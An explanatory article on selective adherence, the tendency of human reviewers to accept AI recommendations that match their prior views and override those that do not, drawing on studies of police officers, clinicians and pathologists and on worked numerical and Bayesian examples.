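# Selective adherence to AI advice: accepting recommendations only when they suit the reviewer

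## What selective adherence is and how it differs from automation bias

Selective adherence is the tendency of people reviewing an AI's recommendations to accept those that fit what they already believe or want and reject the rest, more than the evidence justifies. It differs from automation bias, the best known of the ways people handle machine advice badly, in which they go along with the machine whatever it recommends. People who adhere selectively do overrule the machine, sometimes often, which makes the behaviour hard to spot because careful reviewers overrule it too.

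Both failures arise when an AI system recommends an answer and a person, the reviewer, makes or approves the decision. For example, a hiring tool scores job applicants and a recruiter can change the scores, or a risk model estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and a judge decides on bail. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a version common in data work, where an AI suggests labels for thousands of documents and human annotators check and correct them. Sometimes the law calls for human involvement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias.

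Human reviewers check AI recommendations because the AI will sometimes be wrong. Following a recommendation is called adherence, and deciding against it is called an override. Either can be a mistake. Beck and colleagues call missing an AI's error undercorrection and changing a correct suggestion overcorrection. A good reviewer keeps both low, which is harder than limiting just one, since anyone can avoid undercorrection by rejecting every suggestion.

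### The terms

Advice is congenial when it agrees with what the reviewer already believes or wants in a case, and uncongenial when it conflicts with that. A reviewer adheres selectively when they accept congenial advice more readily than uncongenial advice of the same quality. The comparison must hold quality equal because a gap between the two acceptance rates is not necessarily a fault. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may have good grounds to doubt a program that contradicts her.

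Selective adherence stems from a reviewer's beliefs about the case, such as that an applicant is weak or a claimant is cheating, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion stem from beliefs about machines and habits of using them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, takes its definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation from the system. According to the *International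 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest experimental estimate from Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from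 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not the error rates of any hospital's software.

*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of algorithmic advice because it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical model avoided the model more after seeing it perform, even when they had just seen it beat the human. The researchers' explanation was that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Some writers now use the term for any general distrust of automation, which is not always harmful. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked an AI's readings of greenhouse-gas figures in company reports, and participants who were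 sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who favoured it. Some scepticism may therefore help reviewers, but it is harmful when it leads them to reject good advice along with bad.

Engineers have older terms for relying on automation too much ("misuse") and too little ("disuse"). Selective adherence doesn't fit either term alone, because the same reviewer relies on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

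In the mammogram example, a radiologist with strong automation bias accepts all 12 of the AI's wrong suggestions. One with algorithm aversion rejects most of them, along with many of the correct ones. A selective radiologist accepts suggestions that match her first impression of the image and rejects those that don't. If she thinks a scan is harmless, she accepts a rating of "harmless" even when it is wrong. She also rejects any rating of "suspicious", so she catches the AI's error when that rating is wrong but makes an error herself when it is correct.

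*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning in which a person's wishes steer them towards a particular conclusion. Unlike the other terms, it describes a mental process, whereas selective adherence is a pattern in the reviewer's decisions. A recruiter who wants a friend's son to get the job may check the AI's reasons for rejecting him line by line but accept its reasons for rejecting everyone else without checking them, and may feel diligent while doing so.

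Motivated reasoning is only one possible cause of selective adherence. Another is confirmation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, define as a general inclination to favour information that confirms one's existing beliefs and to undervalue information that conflicts with them. It does not require wanting a particular outcome. A recruiter with no stake in the result can still read an application in the light of a first impression. Laziness can also cause selective adherence if one of the two answers brings less work. It is therefore safer to define selective adherence by the reviewer's decisions and to leave the cause open until there is evidence about it.

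Automation bias and confirmation bias can occur together when a reviewer starts out believing that the AI is good and then looks for confirmation. Recchia and colleagues told people that a model was usually but not always correct, and in one of their two studies let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias seems to have increased their deference to the AI. This hardly counts as selective adherence, because the participants had no expertise in the subject and mostly had no view of their own for the AI to agree or disagree with.

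### Where the term comes from

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, introduced the term in a paper they first posted in March 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They were interested in civil servants who get advice from algorithms, and they brought together two largely separate lines of research.

The first line of research was the psychology of automation, which grew out of studies of cockpits and hospitals. Researchers in this field worry mainly that a machine's presence makes people less vigilant. The second was the behavioural study of public officials, which had shown that officials process information in a biased way. For example, they tend to accept and give weight to performance figures that match their prior beliefs and contest those that don't, even when the figures are unambiguous. Related work on discrimination had shown that group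 stereotypes can affect officials' decisions without their knowing it.

The two traditions lead to different predictions about AI advice. If the automation researchers are right, the source of the advice should matter most, and people should follow an algorithm where they would have questioned a human expert giving the same advice. If the public-administration researchers are right, the content should matter most, and officials should follow advice that fits their picture of the person concerned, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both predictions and found evidence only for the second. They did not rule out automation bias, because algorithms were still new in most government offices and they thought deference might grow as officials got used to them.

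Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach attribute selective adherence to confirmation bias, in which people need less evidence to accept a hypothesis they favour than to give it up. They also warn of a danger specific to AI. Organisations put a person in the loop partly to correct a biased algorithm, but a person who shares the algorithm's prejudice will accept its biased recommendations, and the resulting decisions may then be used to train the next version.

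Early research on selective adherence focused mainly on stereotypes, but the mechanism is not limited to them. Reviewers can also welcome advice because it fits their first impression, benefits them financially, protects them from blame or supports a policy they have defended in public.

### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how each kind of reviewer handles the same work. An AI screens 1,000 job applications and recommends an interview or a rejection for each. Suppose every application has a right answer, and the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer forms a quick impression of each applicant before seeing the recommendation.

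In 600 cases the recommendation is congenial, meaning it matches the reviewer's impression, and the AI is correct in 540 of them and wrong in 60. In the other 400 the recommendation is uncongenial, and the AI is correct in 360 and wrong in 40. The error rate is 10% in both groups. The reviewer therefore can't tell whether the AI has made a mistake from whether it agrees with their impression, and a sensible reviewer would check both groups equally hard.

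An even-handed reviewer catches 70% of the 100 errors, leaving 30. She also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, which adds 45 mistakes and brings the total to 75 wrong decisions. Without a reviewer there would have been 100, so she helps, but by less than her 70 catches suggest.

A selective reviewer catches only 10% of the congenial errors (6 out of 60) but 90% of the uncongenial ones (36 out of 40). That leaves 58 AI errors, 54 of them congenial. He accepts every correct congenial recommendation but rejects 30% of the 360 correct uncongenial ones, which adds 108 mistakes of his own. The total is 166 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if the company had followed the AI without a reviewer.

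Two more invented reviewers show automation bias and algorithm aversion. The reviewer with automation bias catches 10% of errors and never rejects a correct recommendation. The reviewer with algorithm aversion catches 90% of errors and rejects 30% of correct recommendations.

| Reviewer | Overrides of congenial advice (of 600) | Overrides of uncongenial advice (of 400) | Override rate | AI errors left | New errors | Wrong decisions |
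|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Even-handed | 69 | 46 | 11.5% | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Automation bias | 6 | 4 | 1% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Algorithm aversion | 216 | 144 | 36% | 10 | 270 | 280 |
| Selective | 6 | 144 | 15% | 58 | 108 | 166 |

With these numbers, the selective reviewer behaves exactly like the one with automation bias on the 600 cases where the advice suits them, and like the one with algorithm aversion on the other 400. Real people's behaviour will not divide so neatly, but the example is a fair picture of it.

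Most of the damage comes from the 108 good recommendations he rejects. Correct recommendations outnumber errors nine to one, so even a modest rate of wrongful rejection does a lot of harm. If he rejected fewer than about 12% of the correct uncongenial recommendations, instead of 30%, his 42 catches would outweigh the harm and he would be slightly better than no reviewer. Selective adherence always wastes some of the review, and it can make the review worse than having none.

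The selective reviewer's mistakes also tend to follow his first impression, because overriding unwelcome advice in a yes-or-no decision means choosing the answer he already favoured. Of his 166 wrong decisions, 162 match his first impression. The even-handed reviewer's 75 divide almost equally, with 36 going one way and 39 the other. The selective reviewer's first impression alone would have been right in 580 cases out of 1,000, compared with 900 for the AI, yet he decides in line with it 738 times. If his impressions of applicants follow their accents or surnames, his mistakes repeatedly harm the same people, which a simple count of errors would not reveal.

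### Why the override rate is not enough

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are paying attention will probably look first at how often they overrule the AI. A rate near zero is a reasonable cause for concern. But in the example, the selective reviewer overrules the AI 15% of the time and the even-handed reviewer 11.5%, so a manager with only those two numbers would conclude that the selective reviewer was more vigilant. The same manager would worry most about the reviewer with automation bias, who overrules the AI 1% of the time but leaves fewer wrong decisions than the selective reviewer (90 compared with 166).

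No single override rate is correct either, because the right rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the company buys a better system that errs on 20 applications instead of 100, and the even-handed reviewer still catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct advice. She now fixes 14 mistakes but introduces 49. With the 6 she misses, that makes 55 wrong decisions, compared with 20 for the AI alone, so the same habits have become harmful. As AI systems improve, reviewers have to become more discriminating about when to step in to remain useful.

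A count of how often people switch to the AI's view has the same weakness. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold after starting on the other. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* counts those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%. But that rate is a share of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right or already agreed with the expert, so it is a poor guide to how often experts abandon a correct judgement when the AI contradicts it.

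Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured that more directly. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease alone, then showed them the answer of an AI assistant called CORA with its sources. The physicians could keep their answer or change it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong. Under pure automation bias, the first figure would be high and the second near zero, so these physicians were not simply deferring to CORA.

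The physicians were still not judging well. When CORA was wrong but the physician thought at least one of its sources supported its answer, only 8 of the 23 physicians who had started with the correct answer kept it. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, 23 of 25 did. The numbers are small, but the gap is very large. Across both groups, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. *Stuck on Suggestions* counts such changes as a share of all decisions, which here would be 17 of 736, or about 2%.

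Even this pair of measures is incomplete for studying selective adherence, because both cover only cases in which either the physician or the AI was right at first. They leave out congenial errors, in which the two make the same mistake. The counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply 44 decisions in which the physician and the AI both started out wrong, presumably sometimes with the same wrong answer. None of the 44 ended in a correct decision. A physician has little reason to look again when the AI makes the same mistake she did. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

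## How an earlier judgement changes what people make of AI advice

A reviewer usually has some view of a case before reading the AI's recommendation, even if it took only a few seconds to form. They tend to trust the advice more and examine it less if it matches that view, and to trust it less and look for faults if it doesn't. When the two differ, they may keep their view, change it or settle somewhere in between. The advice also changes their confidence, which affects how willing they are to reconsider later.

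The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several experiments show that people trust advice more when it agrees with them and feel surer after hearing it, but researchers know less about how closely people examine it. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), nearly every study of how people use AI advice measures reliance in some way, but many do not measure scepticism or checking. People also more often accept AI advice that contradicts their judgement than a simple account of confirmation bias would suggest.

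### Why people examine unwelcome evidence harder

Earlier psychology research also found this difference in scrutiny. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had people judge a student from information on cards. According to the blog Decision Science News, people who disliked the student turned over a few cards and stopped, while those who liked him searched for a reason to say something nice. Both groups used evidence, but they wanted different amounts before deciding, and those who stopped as soon as the evidence looked right could miss a card that would have changed their opinion.

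Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained how people's wishes can influence their reasoning without their noticing. She distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to be rational. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they adopt it only if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. Each memory may be accurate, so the conclusion feels objective, but they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

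Kunda also argues that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and that strong arguments will often lead them to accept a conclusion they dislike. If that holds for AI advice, reviewers will probably resist unwelcome recommendations most in ambiguous cases, where they can find reasons on either side.

Critics of this research objected in the 1970s that people may reach a convenient conclusion because their existing beliefs make it more plausible, not because they want it to be true. Edwards and Smith (1996) described a version of the asymmetry that needs only beliefs, in which people tend to accept arguments that fit what they already think at face value and scrutinise those that don't. Most experiments on AI advice give participants no reason to want one answer over another, so they probably measure confirmation bias.

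### Police officers and escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports one of the few experiments on AI advice with working police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to help fence off the area around the crime. Each scenario included a map showing two possible locations, and a mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. Officers chose a location and answered five questions about how far they trusted the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the roughly 400 officers who received the survey in 2021, 124 completed at least one scenario, for a total of 294 completed scenarios.

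The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the location that officers would expect and whether it gave a reason. They interviewed police officers to determine which location was expected. Interviewees said, for instance, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway in a fast car, so the expected location was the one near the motorway. The AI's reason for recommending that location, when it gave one, was that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. Its reason for recommending the other location was that this would keep the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

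| Mean trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Uncongenial advice | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it confirmed what they already thought, by an estimated 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Both averages for advice that did not confirm their view are above the midpoint of the scale, so officers trusted that advice too. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm their view is therefore too strong.

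Explanations had no statistically significant effect (p = .328). On average, officers who received uncongenial advice with an explanation trusted it less than other officers trusted congenial advice without one. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The estimate was 0.13 points in favour of explanations, with a confidence interval from 0.40 points in favour to 0.13 against. The explanations were also only a sentence long, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a detailed case for the other location might have affected trust.

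It is less clear whether congeniality changed what the officers did. Selten and colleagues write in their abstract that officers "trust and follow" congenial advice, but their tests support a narrower claim. One test shows that congeniality raised trust, and another that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (p = .045). They don't report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but their regression allows a rough estimate. An officer with the average level of trust in congenial advice would follow a recommendation about 59% of the time, and one with the average level for uncongenial advice about 57% of the time. Congeniality may have had a larger effect in other ways, for example if officers picked the location they would have picked anyway. Another group of officers chose a location without any AI advice, which could have helped to settle this,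 but the researchers left that group out because it did not fit their hypotheses.

The size of the trust effect is uncertain because one problem probably makes it look too small and another may make it look too large. The study based congeniality on interviews, so some officers must have received "uncongenial" advice that they agreed with. Officers did rate the congenial locations as a better match for their professional judgement, but only by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The measured effect is therefore probably smaller than the effect of real disagreement. The second problem is that, among officers who received no explanation, those given congenial advice also reported more trust in technology generally than those given uncongenial advice (5.60 compared with 5.03). Among officers who received explanations, general trust was almost equal, and the effect of congeniality was 0.27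 points instead of 0.53. The researchers suggest that the advice itself may have affected how officers felt about technology, which is possible.

Neither location was objectively right, so the experiment cannot show that officers were wrong to put less trust in advice they disagreed with. They may have been using what they knew about how criminals escape.

### Psychologists and their own diagnoses

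Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan (2024) recorded what participants believed before showing them any advice. They asked mental-health professionals and students to read about a patient and make a preliminary diagnosis, and then showed them a triage recommendation from a mock AI. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the Difference?* that participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and themselves as more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion. Participants' estimates of how likely they were to accept the advice may differ from what they would do with a real patient.

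Rosbach and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other professions. Nazaretsky and colleagues found that teachers were reluctant to accept an AI's predictions that contradicted their beliefs about their students. Wysocki and colleagues studied decisions to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify the decision they had already made, but did not abandon it when the explanations contradicted it. This fits the police result, and suggests that explanations may be better at reassuring people who already agree with the AI than at changing anyone's mind.

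However, people can accept advice that matches their own diagnosis more often without treating it differently from other advice. Someone who ignored the AI and always kept their first diagnosis would appear to accept every matching recommendation and reject all the others. To find out whether people treat the two kinds of advice differently, researchers also need another measure, such as how much weight people give the advice, how long they think about it or how it affects their confidence.

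### How people respond when an AI contradicts them

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues measured time and confidence as well as changes of mind in 81 lay people. Participants read a short description of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a synthetic voice recommend a diagnosis, and chose and rated their confidence again. The software adapted the advice to each person's choices, so everyone heard four congenial recommendations, which agreed with the diagnosis they had just picked, and four that contradicted it. Whether a recommendation was congenial was random.

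| | After agreement | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 4.46 to 5.42 | 4.42 to 4.34 |
| Average time to choose again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The small fall in confidence after contradiction combines two opposite changes. In the 176 trials where participants kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 where they switched to the AI's answer, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

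Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that simple deference to the AI could explain the changes of diagnosis. Their case for confirmation bias rests on confidence and thinking time, especially confidence. They argue that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence from a contradiction as they gained from an agreement, and these participants lost much less. But the people who lost the most confidence in their first diagnosis presumably switched, and their second rating was about a different diagnosis, so their loss does not appear in the figures. The longer thinking time after a disagreement is ambiguous too, because even an unbiased person would need a few more seconds to choose between their own diagnosis and the AI's. The clearest result is that when the AI agreed with them, participants changed their minds in only 4 of 324 trials.

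People also often switched to the AI's answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), another experiment in which people decided before and after seeing AI advice, found even more switching. Participants first disagreed with the AI and then adopted its answer in 19% of cases, while their final decision went against it in 12%. At least 60% of the initial disagreements therefore ended with the AI's answer. Neither experiment tested professionals on their own work, and lay people have less reason to stick to a first guess about a diagnosis than a police officer has to rely on years of experience.

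People may also follow advice that they say they doubt. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared participants' rankings before and after they saw an AI's ranking. Those who started further from the AI judged its advice less correct but moved further towards it. This is partly because they had more room to move, but if they had acted on their doubts, they should have moved less. The paper also cites a study by Yeo and colleagues, in which people could doubt parts of an AI's argument and still be influenced by it overall, particularly if they knew less about the topic. These findings are a reason for caution about the police and psychologist experiments, which rely mainly on what participants said about their trust or intentions.

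### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake

Agreement does most harm when both the reviewer and the AI are wrong. In a study of medical professionals assessing the risk of recurring ear infections, Rosenbacke called this false confirmation. According to Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of the doctors revised a wrong judgement after the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

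Rosbach and colleagues then looked for false confirmation among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years' experience. As in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the task was to estimate tumour-cell percentages. The experts first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

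Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could measure how far the experts moved towards the AI's prediction. An expert who first says 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway. The researchers compared two groups of cases in which the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the prediction. When the prediction was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, experts moved 55% of the way towards it on average. When it was further away, they moved 49% of the way. A regression suggested a larger difference. In the close cases, the weights were 0.60 for the AI's prediction and 0.25 for the expert's own estimate, while in the distant cases they were 0.43 and 0.47.

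These results are suggestive, but the comparison has problems. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one the final answer followed. The researchers also included close cases only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the other two, and did not apply that rule to the distant cases. Selecting cases partly by their outcomes can by itself create a difference between the two groups. The experts had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so they may have had a different figure in mind when they saw the advice.

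Predictions far from the experts' own estimates still had a large effect. Moving 49% of the way across a 40-point gap changes an estimate by about 20 points, while moving 55% of the way across a 10-point gap changes it by 5.5. The experts could therefore give distant predictions slightly less weight and still change their answers much more because of them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* too, people who started further from the AI moved further towards it.

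The experts were also more confident in their wrong estimates when the AI's estimate was close to theirs. They rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 in these cases, compared with 3.24 when the AI's estimate was far from theirs. The AI's agreement may not explain the whole difference, because an image that looks easy could both raise experts' confidence and bring their estimates closer to the AI's. The experiment with lay people is better evidence that agreement itself raises confidence, because the researchers randomly chose when the AI would agree.

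A reviewer can reasonably be more confident when the AI agrees with them, but how much more depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong and the AI gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong in about 30 cases. They will agree in about 660 cases, and fewer than 5% of those shared answers will be wrong. Now suppose the same features mislead both of them, so that they are both wrong in 80 cases. They will then agree in 760 cases, and more than 10% of the shared answers will be wrong. The reviewer will also see no disagreement in 80 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong.

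People do not seem to make much allowance for this. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which people grew more confident when several opinions agreed, even though the opinions were redundant. The AI's stated confidence also affects people's own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the average gap between participants' confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points before the advice to 3.0 points after it, and their confidence matched the AI's more closely when they ended up agreeing with it. An overconfident AI could therefore make a reviewer overconfident in a mistake they share.

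Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the experts relied more on the AI overall, moving 55% of the way towards its predictions with the countdown and 49% without it. They still ended up closer to predictions that were near their first estimates, but this link was slightly weaker with the countdown. The researchers suggest that automation bias took over, which is plausible, but the greater reliance on the AI may itself explain the weaker link. Even experts who gave every prediction equal weight would end up further from the distant ones, and the link would weaken as they gave the AI more weight. The result therefore shows that hurried experts relied more on the AI, but not whether they became less biased towards predictions they agreed with.

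### How firmly the reviewer holds the first view

A tentative first impression has less influence than a firm one. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, studied this in three experiments with family doctors in the UK. In the first, 194 doctors read two short cases, gave an initial diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one case, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses, which the researchers presented as the output of a decision aid. Finally, they received more information about the patient that fitted the obvious diagnosis but also others.

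The list made little difference. Doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with it and 47% without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Their initial certainty mattered more, and each extra point of certainty reduced the odds of a change by about 20%. Across the three experiments, doctors who were confident in their first diagnosis then searched for less information and evaluated it with more bias. Kourtidis and colleagues also suggest that such a list may backfire, because doctors who see their own diagnosis on it may take this as support, although the list is meant to make them consider alternatives.

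*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies of AI advice to clinicians, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect recommendations. Confidence protects a doctor from bad advice but also makes her slow to accept good corrections, so its overall effect depends on how often her first judgement is right.

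When reviewers see the AI's answer before they have formed a view, it can take the place of their own first impression. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated patients whom an AI system had incorrectly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Most gave those patients more doses and later judged the drug to be more effective for them. Physicians' liking for AI and their belief in the system's reliability made no difference, although the researchers had expected the effect mainly in physicians with those attitudes. Because these physicians deferred to the AI at the start and their later judgements matched its classification, an observer who saw only those judgements might have taken the classification for the physicians' own opinion.

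### Sharing the reasons but not the conclusion

Advice consists of a conclusion and reasons for it, and a person can like one without the other. Most of these experiments treat advice as either agreeing with the person or not, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated conclusions from reasons in an experiment with 121 people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might advise someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children.

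Participants chose to consult the third adviser most often, 40% of the time. That was about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their conclusion and 8 points more than the one that agreed with them completely. If they had simply preferred agreeable conclusions, they would have chosen the third adviser least often. People seem willing to hear an unwelcome answer, and even to seek one out, when it starts from what matters to them. It may be relevant that the explanations in the police experiment appealed to facts about escape routes, which the officers could dispute from experience, whereas these advisers began with values the participants already held.

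The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. Their choices moved towards the adviser that agreed with them completely, but no adviser was a consistent favourite. Participants rejected all three advisers more often as the tasks gave the AI more control, from 12% of the time when they would only consult the AI to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured which adviser people wanted to ask, and wanting to hear a different opinion is easier than acting on it. The researchers inferred from the values questionnaire which option each participant would favour, so some participants may have favoured the "opposite" option all along. The dilemmas had no right answers, and nobody was waiting for a decision. A recruiter or a doctor who has already made a judgement may be less curious about the case against it.

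## When it is reasonable to distrust advice you disagree with

Someone with good evidence for a belief should trust a source less when it contradicts that belief. If a weather app reports heavy rain in your street while you are standing there in sunshine, you have reason to doubt its report for the next town too. A reviewer with sound reasons for a judgement can likewise lose trust in an AI that disagrees, and override it, without being biased. This is a serious objection to much of the evidence on selective adherence. For example, Selten and colleagues found that police officers trusted unexpected advice less, which a perfectly rational officer would also do.

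### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large this effect should be. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a case is high risk, and her evidence justifies that figure. She has no experience with the AI and thinks it is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time).

Imagine 1,000 reviewers in exactly her position. The case is high risk for 800 of them, and half of them have a good AI.

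| | AI says "high risk" | AI says "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI, high-risk case | 360 | 40 |
| Good AI, low-risk case | 10 | 90 |
| Useless AI, high-risk case | 200 | 200 |
| Useless AI, low-risk case | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 620 | 380 |

If the AI rates the case "low risk", she is one of the 380. Only 130 of them have a good AI, so the chance that hers is good falls from 50% to about 34%. The case is still high risk for 240 of the 380, or 63%, so she should override the AI if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the AI rates the case "high risk", the chance that the AI is good rises to about 60%, and she should be 90% sure that the case is high risk.

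This reviewer accepts advice she agrees with, rejects advice she disagrees with and adjusts her opinion of the AI to match, even though she does not prefer either answer. Her decision alone would not distinguish her from someone who wanted the case to be high risk, so researchers need special experimental designs to separate motives from beliefs.

Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly with odds:

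odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this advice if the case is high risk, divided by the probability of getting it if the case is low risk. Averaged over the possibilities that the AI is good or useless, the chance of hearing "low risk" is 30% for a high-risk case and 70% for a low-risk one. A reviewer who was 80% sure the case was high risk started with odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 30/70 gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

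If a reviewer's best guess is that the AI is right 70% of the time, she should override it only when she is more than 70% sure of her own view. How much a disagreement affects her trust in the AI also depends on how sure she was.

| Confidence in her view before the advice | Chance the AI is good, if it agrees | Chance the AI is good, if it disagrees | Confidence in her view, if it agrees | Confidence in her view, if it disagrees |
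|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% | 78% | 39% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% | 98% | 89% |

Scientists show a similar pattern when they judge each other's work. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran an experiment with advanced science students and a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and among the students the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Bayes' rule predicts both results, so they don't show bias on their own. To show bias, a researcher would also need to know how much difference the scientists' evidence justified.

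Judging sources by whether they agree with you can have bad effects even when everyone reasons correctly. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is and rationally think better of it when its reports match their expectations. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality then slant their reports towards what readers already believe, which can leave everybody worse off. In the model, the slant is less severe when readers get independent evidence of what happened. AI companies would face a similar temptation if customers judged AI systems mainly by how often the systems agreed with them.

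### What the calculation does not excuse

The calculation is reliable only if the 80% starting estimate is sound. Suppose a reviewer's evidence justifies only a 50% chance of high risk, but he wants the case to be high risk and persuades himself that the chance is 80%. When the AI says "low risk", he calculates a 63% chance of high risk and overrides the AI. Had he started from 50%, he would have calculated 30%. Because every step after the starting estimate was correct, he may sincerely believe that he has treated the AI fairly.

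Giving even odds that the AI is good makes sense only when the system is unfamiliar. Suppose the reviewer has learned the outcomes of ten earlier cases, and the AI was right in nine. A good AI is about 40 times as likely as a useless one to produce that record, so she should now be about 98% sure that hers is good. If its advice then contradicts her judgment, she should still be about 95% sure that it is good. The chance that the case is high risk falls from 80% to 33%, so she should follow the advice. If she keeps overriding the AI as if it were new, she is ignoring its track record, which is the best evidence she has about it.

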